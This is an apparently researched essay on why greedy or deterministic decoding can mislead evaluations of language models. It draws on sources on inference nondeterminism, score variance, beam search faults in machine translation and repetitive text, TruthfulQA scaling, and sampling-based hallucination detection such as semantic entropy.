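Thinking Machines Lab measured the combined effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weights model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 runs produced the same text. One prompt isn't enough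 to tell how common the problem is, but this result is strong evidence that changes in the order of addition caused the variation.

In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work, for SGLang, a program that many people use to run models. Even with such a mode, a researcher with a different GPU or software version may get different text.

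### Different texts, similar scores

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so a grader would mark them the same. Because a change in the text doesn't always change the score, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured variation in text and scores separately in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five hosted models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points in accuracy.

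The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o when the prompt included worked examples. The middle columns give the share of questions on which all ten runs agreed.

| Task | Same text | Same answer | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Humorous edits of names | 0.0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

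For the humorous edits, the wording changed on every question, but the chosen option almost never did. College mathematics was much less stable. Of its 100 questions, GPT-4o got 44 right in every run and 88 right in at least one, so its results on 44 questions varied between runs. If it had an even chance of getting each of those right, the total score would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and the best and worst of ten runs would typically be about ten points apart. The score is steadier than the results on individual questions because many of the changes cancel out.

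Atil and colleagues also report a gap of about 70 points between the share of questions that a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time. This is easy to misread as a difference between two runs. They could only guess at the cause, because other companies ran the models. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic, which fits the later explanation about batches.

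In the NeurIPS paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues tested four open-weights models on hardware they controlled. They used 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The least stable model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of its greedy answers in BF16 diverged at some point between setups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 1.04 points. In FP32, a 32-bit format, 2.2% of the answers diverged.

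The same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The BF16 figure is the source of the "9% variation" in the paper's abstract. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems, but that is still enough to reverse many comparisons between models. FP32 would avoid this variation but roughly double memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and converting its numbers to 32 bits for each calculation.

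Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling. With 16 sampled answers per problem in BF16, the model's average score on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.72 points between setups. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.37 points, but this took 64 times as many answers as a greedy run. The comparison with greedy decoding is not exact, because the sampling tests covered six setups and did not vary the type of GPU. Still, a researcher who wants others to get the same score may do better to average many sampled answers than to set the temperature to zero. Yuan and colleagues recommend this when there is enough computing power, and recommend FP32 for a single greedy run.

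### Repeatable and representative

If engineers removed all numerical variation, a greedy test would give the same text every time, but that text would be no more typical of the model than before.

Repeating a greedy run doesn't reveal the output distribution either, even when the runs differ. When two tokens nearly tie, rounding errors determine which one is picked, and how often each is picked depends on the hardware and the server's load. For example, the greedy runs split 992 to 8 between two versions of Feynman's birthplace. The two tokens at that point presumably had similar probabilities, since rounding could reverse their order, so sampling would have produced each of them often.

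A single sampled answer is no more representative of how a model responds to a prompt than a greedy one. In refusal tests, whether the response is labelled a refusal can change with the random seed. Estimating how often a behaviour occurs requires sampling repeatedly from the same prompt.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between "bitwise determinism" (identical output), "distributional reproducibility" (stable frequencies of different outputs) and "semantic stability" (a stable meaning or task result). They argue that developers should aim for the last two by default, and that deterministic inference "kills" a model's ability to express uncertainty. This seems too strong as an objection to deterministic arithmetic, because a researcher who fixes both the random numbers and the order of the additions can still draw a hundred varied answers,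 and someone with the same hardware and software can reproduce every one. The objection applies much better to reporting one greedy answer per prompt.

### Miller's argument against lowering the temperature

Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to get a less noisy score, but Miller argues that this often doesn't work. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, because people usually want to know about a skill and not about those particular questions.

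The score then has two sources of noise. One is the choice of questions, since another draw might have been easier. The other is the choice of answers, since the model might have answered the same questions differently. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer to a question. With $n$ questions and $K$ sampled answers to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{K}\right)$$

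Asking more questions reduces both terms, while sampling more answers per question reduces only the second. Greedy decoding removes the second term, but it replaces each $p$ with 0 or 1, which can increase the first.

Take again Miller's true-or-false questions, with $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of $p$ is 1/2 and the average of $p^2$ is 1/3, so the variance of $p$ is $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$. The average of $p(1-p)$ is $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. With $K$ sampled answers, the variance per question is therefore

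$$\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{6K}$$

Under greedy decoding, the second term is zero, but the first rises to 1/4, as shown earlier. The last column below shows the resulting standard error for a test of 100 questions.

| Method | Variance per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, any number of runs | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| 1 sampled answer | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| 2 sampled answers | 1/6 | 4.1 points |
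| 4 sampled answers | 1/8 | 3.5 points |
| 10 sampled answers | 1/10 | 3.2 points |
| Unlimited sampled answers | 1/12 | 2.9 points |

If greedy decoding leaves the average score unchanged, it has exactly the same variance as one sampled answer per question, because any score that can only be 0 or 1 and has an average of $m$ has a variance of $m(1-m)$. Greedy decoding removes the variance from sampling answers, but the variance from the choice of questions grows by the same amount. Getting the same score on a rerun therefore doesn't show that the score is precise. A new set of 100 questions would typically move it by about five points or more.

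Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this trade in real results. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 changed the main source of noise from the answers to the questions, but the total noise stayed about the same.

Greedy decoding can also change the average, as in Miller's case of chances between 1/3 and 1, where it scores 3/4 instead of 2/3. The variance of the greedy score is $3/4 \times 1/4 = 3/16$, which is slightly below the 2/9 for one sampled answer but about five times the 1/27 that unlimited sampling would approach. The error of 1/12 in the average, or about eight points, remains however many questions the test has. (Didenko and colleagues merge Miller's two examples and give a variance of 1/4 for the case with a greedy average of 3/4, which is impossible for a yes-or-no score.)

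The argument depends on treating the questions as a sample. Wang gives cases where this would be wrong, such as a driving test whose questions are published in advance or a list of important unsolved problems. In these cases the choice of questions adds no noise, so a deterministic greedy score is noise-free, though it still measures only the greedy answers.

### Where a greedy run is useful

Greedy decoding is convenient for debugging. A programmer who reorganises the code around a model may want to confirm that its behaviour hasn't changed. With deterministic arithmetic and greedy decoding, any difference in the output points to the new code, and a few prompts may be enough to reveal it. The output doesn't need to be representative for this purpose. Even Joshi and colleagues call bitwise determinism extremely valuable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that an update hasn't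 broken something.

Greedy scoring is easier to justify in paired comparisons, where two models answer the same questions and the evaluator studies the difference on each one. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so pairing cancels much of the noise from the choice of questions.

Suppose an update raises a model's chance of answering correctly by two percentage points on each of 1,000 true-or-false questions, whose chances are again spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Under greedy decoding, the chance of a correct answer rises past one-half on about 20 questions, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and those answers change from wrong to right. With one sampled answer per question from each version, the expected gain is also about 20, but the standard deviation is about 18, so the improvement could easily go unnoticed. An evaluator would need roughly 17 sampled answers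 per question from each version to match the precision of the greedy comparison.

This is a best case for greedy decoding. If the update helped only on questions the model already got right 80% of the time, the greedy comparison would show no change. The comparison also depends on questions where the model's top answers are nearly tied, and rounding errors can flip those answers, so both versions should run on the same hardware with the same number format and batch size.

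Real models also differ in less regular ways than those in the example above, so pairing them reduces the variance much less. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the accuracy of one of them. This is about half the variance of an unpaired comparison. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy need to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be statistically significant, or 8 points for a paired one. When Wang also averaged over many sampled answers, a difference of 2 to 4 points was enough.

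## Faults of the model or of the decoding rule: translation and repetitive text

A stable answer can still mislead researchers about what a model has learned. The earliest clear case comes from machine translation. By the late 2010s, researchers had found that neural systems wrote translations that were too short and overused common words. Translations also got worse when a wider beam search found more probable ones. Researchers mostly attributed these faults to the models or their training, but nearly all the evidence came from searching for the most probable translation.

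### The charge against translation models

Beam search often misses the mode, which is the translation the model rates most probable, so nobody knew what these translations looked like until Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found them by exact search. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation only becomes less probable as it grows. The search can therefore drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. This method is too slow for practical use, but it always finds the mode.

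They translated 2,169 English sentences into German in three ways. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, on a scale up to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable remaining translations were still less than half as long as the source. They concluded that the models had an inherent bias towards short text, and that beam search worked only because it made the right number of search errors.

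*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, divides faults into search errors, where the decoder misses the most probable translation, and model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. If the most probable translation is empty, the fault can only be a model error under this scheme. The scheme leaves out the possibility that the most probable translation is the wrong thing to look for.

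### Samples compared with beam search

Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued for that possibility in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori", is the usual name for choosing the mode.) They trained models to translate in both directions between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. They had about 5.9 million sentence pairs for German and very few for the other two.

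For each language, they kept 6,000 sentence pairs out of training and compared three sets of translations: the human ones, random samples from the model with its probabilities unchanged, and the output of beam search. Samples from a well-trained model should have the same statistics as the human translations. They checked length, the frequency of single words and adjacent word pairs, and how often one word came somewhere before another.

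The samples matched the human translations reasonably well in length, while beam search usually produced shorter text. Beam search also agreed least with the training data on nearly all the word statistics. The samples were either as close to the training data as the human translations were or a little further away. Since the samples and the beam outputs came from the same models, beam search must have caused most of the shortness and the overuse of common words.

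An earlier experiment helps explain the word frequencies. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) picked ten words and replaced each occurrence in the training data with one of two substitutes, at a rate they controlled. Samples from a model trained on the altered data closely matched that rate, but beam search greatly overused whichever substitute was more common. Greedy decoding similarly rounds probabilities on true-or-false questions.

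Eikema and Aziz also measured the total probability of the likely translations. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence, added up the probabilities of the distinct translations, and checked whether the beam search output was among them. The ranges below cover the averages for different translation directions.

| | Held-out training text, all languages | Test text, German | Test text, Nepali and Sinhala |
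|---|---|---|---|
| Probability covered by 1,000 samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences whose beam output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

If a translation never appears in 1,000 samples, its probability is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. So for most of the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, beam search returned a text that the model would hardly ever produce by sampling. Empty translations were also rare. Depending on the translation direction, between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences had at least one empty translation in 1,000 samples, and those sentences had 1.2 on average. Even in the direction where they were most common, roughly one sample in 2,500 was empty.

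Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is "essentially arbitrary" as a summary of such a distribution. This seems right for the test sentences, but less so for the held-out text, where the beam output was often among the samples. They don't claim that a random sample makes a good translation. On the English-to-German test text, single samples scored 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, while beam search scored 34.9.

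### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation system still has to return one sentence. Eikema and Aziz proposed choosing it by minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method that they adapted to random samples. It returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to everything else the model might produce. With sampled translations $y_1, \dots, y_S$ and a measure of similarity $u$, called the utility function, the choice is

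$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1,\dots,y_S\}} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y_s, h)$$

Aziz and Eikema (2025), in *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, give an example with five sampled translations of a Dutch sentence. Four are versions of "The weather is nice today" and the fifth is empty. Because the four resemble one another and the empty one resembles none of them, a rule that picks the sample most similar to the others can't choose the empty one, even if it is the most probable single text.

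To apply the method to the six-answer example from the first section, let $u$ be 1 if two answers are both refusals or both comply, and 0 otherwise. A compliant answer then has an average utility of 0.8 and the refusal has 0.2, so the rule returns a compliant answer. If the refusal is moved to B1, where beam search returns it, the rule still returns a compliant answer, with an average utility of 0.64 against 0.36 for the refusal. If $u$ is 1 only for identical texts, the rule returns the mode. Searching for the mode is therefore the same as minimum Bayes risk decoding with a very strict utility function, as Eikema and Aziz note.

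They tested the method with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR as the utility function. These are the METEOR scores on the test text.

| Direction | Beam search | One sample | Minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 34.9 | 20.5 | 31.5 |
| German to English | 39.4 | 26.6 | 37.3 |
| English to Nepali | 31.3 | 30.6 | 34.9 |
| Nepali to English | 17.2 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
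| Sinhala to English | 18.4 | 13.7 | 17.7 |

The paper describes the method as consistently better than beam search for the two languages with little data, but on the test text this is true only for translation into those languages. The comparison also favours the new method, because METEOR was used both to choose the translations and to score them. Müller and Sennrich (2021) found in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* that the method did best on whichever measure was closest to its utility function, and that it did not generally beat beam search.

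They also found that minimum Bayes risk decoding has biases of its own. For Azerbaijani to English, its translations averaged between 13.0 and 15.9 tokens, depending on the utility function, compared with 15.5 for human translations and 15.2 for samples. It still overused common words, though less than beam search did.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding was much less affected by bad training data than beam search was. Müller and Sennrich replaced some of the translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. When about 10% were copies, beam search copied the source around 50% of the time, and minimum Bayes risk decoding less than 10%. Anyone who saw only the beam search output would have greatly overestimated how often the model copies.

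According to Aziz and Eikema, the method has since beaten beam search in translation by using better, neural measures of similarity, but it still takes a lot of computation because it compares every candidate with every other. It also still gives an evaluator only one answer. In the refusal example, that answer correctly shows that the model usually complies, but it reduces a compliance rate of 80% to "yes".

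### Repetitive text

Holtzman and colleagues found a similar problem in open-ended writing. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding rule. They called a text repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to the model. At a perplexity of 12, the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

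| Text | Repetitive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, k = 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Nearly three in four texts produced by greedy decoding were repetitive, while plain sampling from the same model produced repetitive texts slightly less often than people did. Each time a phrase recurs, the model assigns a higher probability to another repetition. After a few rounds, repeating the phrase is the most probable continuation, so greedy decoding keeps choosing it. The tendency to continue such a loop is a property of the model, but sampling rarely enters one. Beam search produced a smaller share of repetitive texts than greedy decoding, partly because its texts get shorter as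 the beam widens. On one prompt, with a beam of 64 or more, GPT-2 stopped before producing any text, much like the translation models.

Sampling from GPT-2 exposed a different fault. If the model had learned to write exactly as people do, its samples would be about as predictable to it as human text, but their perplexity was nearly twice as high, and many were incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues blame tens of thousands of unlikely tokens to which the model gives too much total probability. Greedy decoding hides this fault of the model because it always picks the most likely token.

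### What a bad mode reveals

The argument of Eikema and Aziz has two premises:

1. The fault appears in the most probable output, or in the output of a search for it.
2. That output holds very little of the total probability.

A fault in greedy output need not be common in the rest of the model's distribution, so finding one is not enough to show that the model or its training caused it.

The second premise is true of almost any long text, good or bad. A 200-token text with a perplexity of 1.5 has a probability of about 1 in $10^{35}$, so sampling would practically never produce any particular one of GPT-2's greedy texts. But a kind of text can be common even if each example of it is rare. Refusals, for instance, can be common because they have many possible wordings. The premises therefore leave open whether the model is at fault. To show that it isn't, someone has to count how often the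 fault occurs in samples, as Eikema and Aziz did for short translations and Holtzman and colleagues did for repetition.

For some tasks the second premise is false. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compares models of the same kind trained to translate and to correct grammar. A sentence has many good translations but few good corrections. In grammar correction, the most probable output had an average probability of 40%, beam search always found it once the beam was wider than ten, and wide beams did not make the corrections worse. A fault in the most probable output of such a model would therefore be strong evidence about the model itself.

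Defenders of the original charge can reply that a bad mode is still a fact about the learned distribution, because the model does give the empty translation a higher probability than any good one. Shi, Xiao and Knight support this reply in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020). Their training data contained no empty translations, so a well-trained model should have given them almost no probability. They traced the problem to two design choices.

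One is label smoothing, a training technique that takes a little probability from the correct token and spreads it over all the others. The table converts their German-to-English figures into odds, using their example of a 20-word translation.

| | Good 20-word translation | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 7,600 |
| With label smoothing | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

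One cause of empty translations is label smoothing, which made the empty translation more probable than one of the correct length, even though it also made empty translations rarer. Another is that every sentence ends with the same end marker, whatever its length, so the model gives the marker some probability even at the start. When Shi and colleagues used a different marker for each length, the share of empty translations under a very wide beam fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the typical probability of an empty translation fell to about 1 in 20 trillion.

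The bad mode reflected a real flaw that engineers could fix. But it was a very poor guide to the flaw's size, because an output that was the most probable one for half of the sentences would typically come up once in 12,000 samples.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model can have a bad mode, and they found more evidence of this mismatch in a Chinese-to-English model. As sentences got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, yet the mode was empty more often because the remaining probability was spread over more good translations. When they fixed the output at a sufficient length, the most probable translation was nearly always fluent and relevant, though they could test this only up to 12 tokens. For LLaMA-7B, most of the prompts with a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, which fits the same explanation.

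Sampling can also reveal model errors that the mode doesn't show. Ott and colleagues compared pairs of human translations of the same English sentence into French and got an average BLEU score of 44.5. Pairs of samples from their model scored only 28.6. The model's translations varied much more than the human ones, which means the model spread its probability too widely. This criticism is better supported than the one based on empty modes, because it compares the model's whole range of outputs with the human range.

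Researchers still disagree about why the mode, a model's most probable output, can be poor. *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021) compared the most probable texts at each stage from data to decoding and found losses at every stage, so there may be no single cause. In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) finds all the existing explanations incomplete and suggests another, that models spread probability over many outputs because they have to handle inputs they have never seen. On this view, a good mode is possible, but there is no reason to expect one.

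## Truthfulness: a scaling result that held, and uncertainty that one answer hides

In translation, random samples showed that beam search had caused many of the faults that researchers had blamed on the models. A well-known result about truthfulness also came from deterministic decoding. Larger language models gave more false answers than smaller ones to questions that invite a popular misconception, and this result held up under a similar check.

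### Larger models and popular falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. Larger models are better at imitating their training text, which contains these falsehoods, so the researchers expected them to repeat the falsehoods more often. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered, "You smash a mirror."

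Lin and colleagues generated one greedy answer per question and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. They graded separately whether each answer was informative. The table shows GPT-3's results with the default prompt.

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
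| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The share of truthful answers fell by almost half from the smallest model to the largest, as false answers rose from 63% to about 80%. The whole decline came from truthful but uninformative answers, which fell from about 23% to 2%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly.

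The choice of questions could have exaggerated the trend, because Lin and colleagues filtered some of them using only the largest GPT-3. They drew several random answers to each question at nonzero temperatures and dropped the questions the model consistently answered correctly, which could lower its score relative to the others. That left 437 questions, and they then wrote another 380 without testing them. On the 380 untested questions, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) still fell from 0.378 for the smallest model to 0.284 for the largest, though the second-largest did worst, at 0.258. On all 817 questions it fell from 0.330 to 0.209, so the filter probably explains some of the decline, but not most of it.

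In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test at temperature 1 with several model sizes and prompts. One version drew a single answer to each question, and the other drew 20 and kept the one whose tokens had the highest log-probability. GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained to grade answers, marked them. Larger models were again less truthful.

This check could have detected a large change. The greedy scores had fallen by 16.6 percentage points, while the standard error of a score based on one sampled answer to each of 817 questions is at most 1.7 points. GPT-judge also agreed closely with the human graders on greedy answers, scoring the smallest GPT-3 at 35.9% and the largest at 20.6%.

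A multiple-choice version of the test involves no generated text at all. For each question $q$, Lin and colleagues computed the probability of every true and false answer on a prepared list, and scored the model by the true answers' share of the total:

$$\frac{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{true}} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{true}} P(a \mid q)+\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{false}} P(a \mid q)}$$

Larger models did worse here too. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models, the version with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than the one with 125 million. This score doesn't depend on a decoding rule, but it covers only the answers on the list. No model did significantly better than random guessing.

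The main finding holds for the models that Lin and colleagues tested, but not for later ones, because developers changed how they trained them. An updated version of the paper reports results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, and an Anthropic model trained to answer as if it had a prompt asking for honesty. Among the largest of these, truthfulness rose with size again, though slowly. Without the training on that prompt, Anthropic's model showed the original decline.

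More recent greedy scores also rise with model size. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025) report that Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions gave truthful answers 49.6% of the time with 3 billion parameters and 58.8% with 7 billion. They used 417 of the questions and a different automatic judge, so these figures are not comparable with the 2021 scores.

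### A stable error or one guess among many

The sampling check supports a claim about averages, but a single false greedy answer doesn't show whether the model would give that answer nearly every time when sampled, or whether it is only the most likely of many guesses.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it can change with the random seed. In their example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes gives the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. They treat a misconception learned from the training data as a different problem, because the model repeats it consistently.

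Suppose a tester asks two models where a little-known composer died. The right answer is Graz, but both models answer "Vienna" under greedy decoding. The tester then draws ten answers from each model at temperature 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | Vienna | Vienna |
| Sampled answers | Vienna 9, Graz 1 | Vienna 3, Graz 2, Prague 2, Linz 1, Munich 1, Trieste 1 |
| SelfCheckGPT score | 0.1 | 0.7 |
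| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 1.70 |

A greedy test would record the same error for both models. The last two rows come from methods that distinguish them without using the right answer.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) generates a main answer at temperature zero and 20 more at temperature 1. In the version that worked best, another model checks whether each sample supports each sentence of the main answer. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average across the samples. For model B, seven of the ten samples don't support "Vienna", so the score is 0.7.

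They tested this on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia articles, mostly about people. Human annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The table shows how well different methods picked out each kind of sentence, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100. A random ranking scores about the percentage of sentences that are of that kind.

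| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities, best measure | 87.5 | 54.0 |
| SelfCheckGPT, best version | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The 93.4 is less impressive than it looks because most of the sentences were inaccurate. The second column is a harder test, and the method clearly helped there too. It also ranked whole passages well, with a correlation of 78.3 (out of 100) with human judgments. Four samples gave 76.5, so most of the benefit came from the first few samples. The correlation rose to 85.9 when Manakul and colleagues compared the sentences with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, so agreement among samples is a useful but incomplete substitute for checking the facts.

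Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures how widely the model's answers are spread over different meanings. It has three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the question. They used ten, at temperature 1 with top-k and nucleus sampling.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, and another language model makes that judgment.
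3. Estimate the probability $P(c)$ of each group $c$ and compute the entropy.

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

In the simplest version, $P(c)$ is the share of samples in group $c$. For model A this gives $-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)$, or about 0.33. The result would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning.

The second step matters because answers with the same meaning can be worded differently. Suppose model A's nine Vienna answers used three different wordings, three times each. The entropy over exact texts would be 1.31, which would make the model look almost as uncertain as model B.

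Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more certain than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and an entropy that ignores meaning averaged 0.691. Some mistakes came from how the method grouped answers. When a model answered a question about a launch date sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998", the method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

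### Errors that sampling misses

Neither method would flag model A, because its error is stable. The falsehoods that TruthfulQA tests for are also stable if the model has learned them well, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address such errors.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all matched it in meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models got larger, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on the others. The scaling result is more informative than the low AUROC, which follows almost directly from the definition, since an answer that never varies has the lowest possible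 entropy.

How stable an error looks also depends on the temperature. If 15 out of 15 samples agree at temperature 0.5, we can be 95% confident that the model gives that answer at least 82% of the time at that temperature. For a one-token answer with a single rival, 82% at temperature 0.5 corresponds to 68% at temperature 1. Users who sample at the usual setting might therefore get a different answer quite often for some of these self-consistent errors.

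A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples and which more sampling therefore cannot reveal. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal states of both the model that wrote the answer and a second model that read it. For all four models they tested, this detector caught self-consistent errors better than one that used the first model alone.

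Long answers contain another kind of stable error. Once a model has written one false statement, more can become very likely because the rest of the answer continues from it. Using four Qwen3 models, Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with the ones directly after it. There were nearly four times as many later claims, and their semantic entropy was about 30% lower. A tester who samples only from the middle of such an answer could conclude that the model would make these errors every time, when they actually followed from one unlucky token.

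Other successors to these methods mostly try to reduce the computation required or provide more information. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to estimate semantic entropy with less computation. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a 2026 extension of SelfCheckGPT, includes a measure of how rarely an answer's words, or words with similar meanings, occur in the samples. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) combines entropy with a "breaking" temperature, at which the model loses confidence in its answer. This could distinguish a firmly learned fact from one that greedy decoding selects by a small margin.

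*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tested error detection at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally produced answers with more varied meanings but didn't consistently make errors easier to detect, because some of the added variety was unrelated to errors. The best temperature depended on the set of questions.

### When greedy text is more accurate

Sampling reveals uncertainty, but the sampled text may contain more errors. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had base models continue short prompts with greedy decoding and with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9, then checked the continuations against Wikipedia. Their main measure is the share of names and other specific entities in the continuations that don't appear in the relevant article. The table gives their results for true prompts.

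| Parameters | Unsupported names, greedy | Unsupported names, nucleus | Repetition, greedy | Repetition, nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 48.6% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 39.9% | 52.4% | 33.1% | 0.2% |
| 530 billion | 20.9% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Greedy decoding produced fewer unsupported names than sampling at every model size. With the largest model, Wikipedia sentences supported 31.9% of the greedy continuations but only 11.8% of the sampled ones. Lee and colleagues explain that a single wrong word can make a sentence false, as when a sampled "1962" replaces "1961" in a date of birth. Greedy decoding avoids such errors when the right word is the most probable one.

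The measure is imperfect because a true statement can include a name that the article leaves out. It correlated well with the judgments of one expert annotator (−0.77) but only moderately with a majority vote of three (−0.46). Greedy text was also far more repetitive, so it may have given readers less information even when it was accurate. After a prompt about lung cancer, the largest model repeated one sentence about the number of new cases until it reached the length limit.

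These results justify recommending greedy decoding for a system that needs accurate names and can tolerate repetition. They also suggest that the models' most probable tokens were right more often than the alternatives. They don't justify reporting 20.9% as the model's error rate, because people who use the same model with nucleus sampling will see 33.3%. Plain sampling might well do even worse, since it keeps the many improbable tokens that nucleus sampling removes at a threshold of 0.9.

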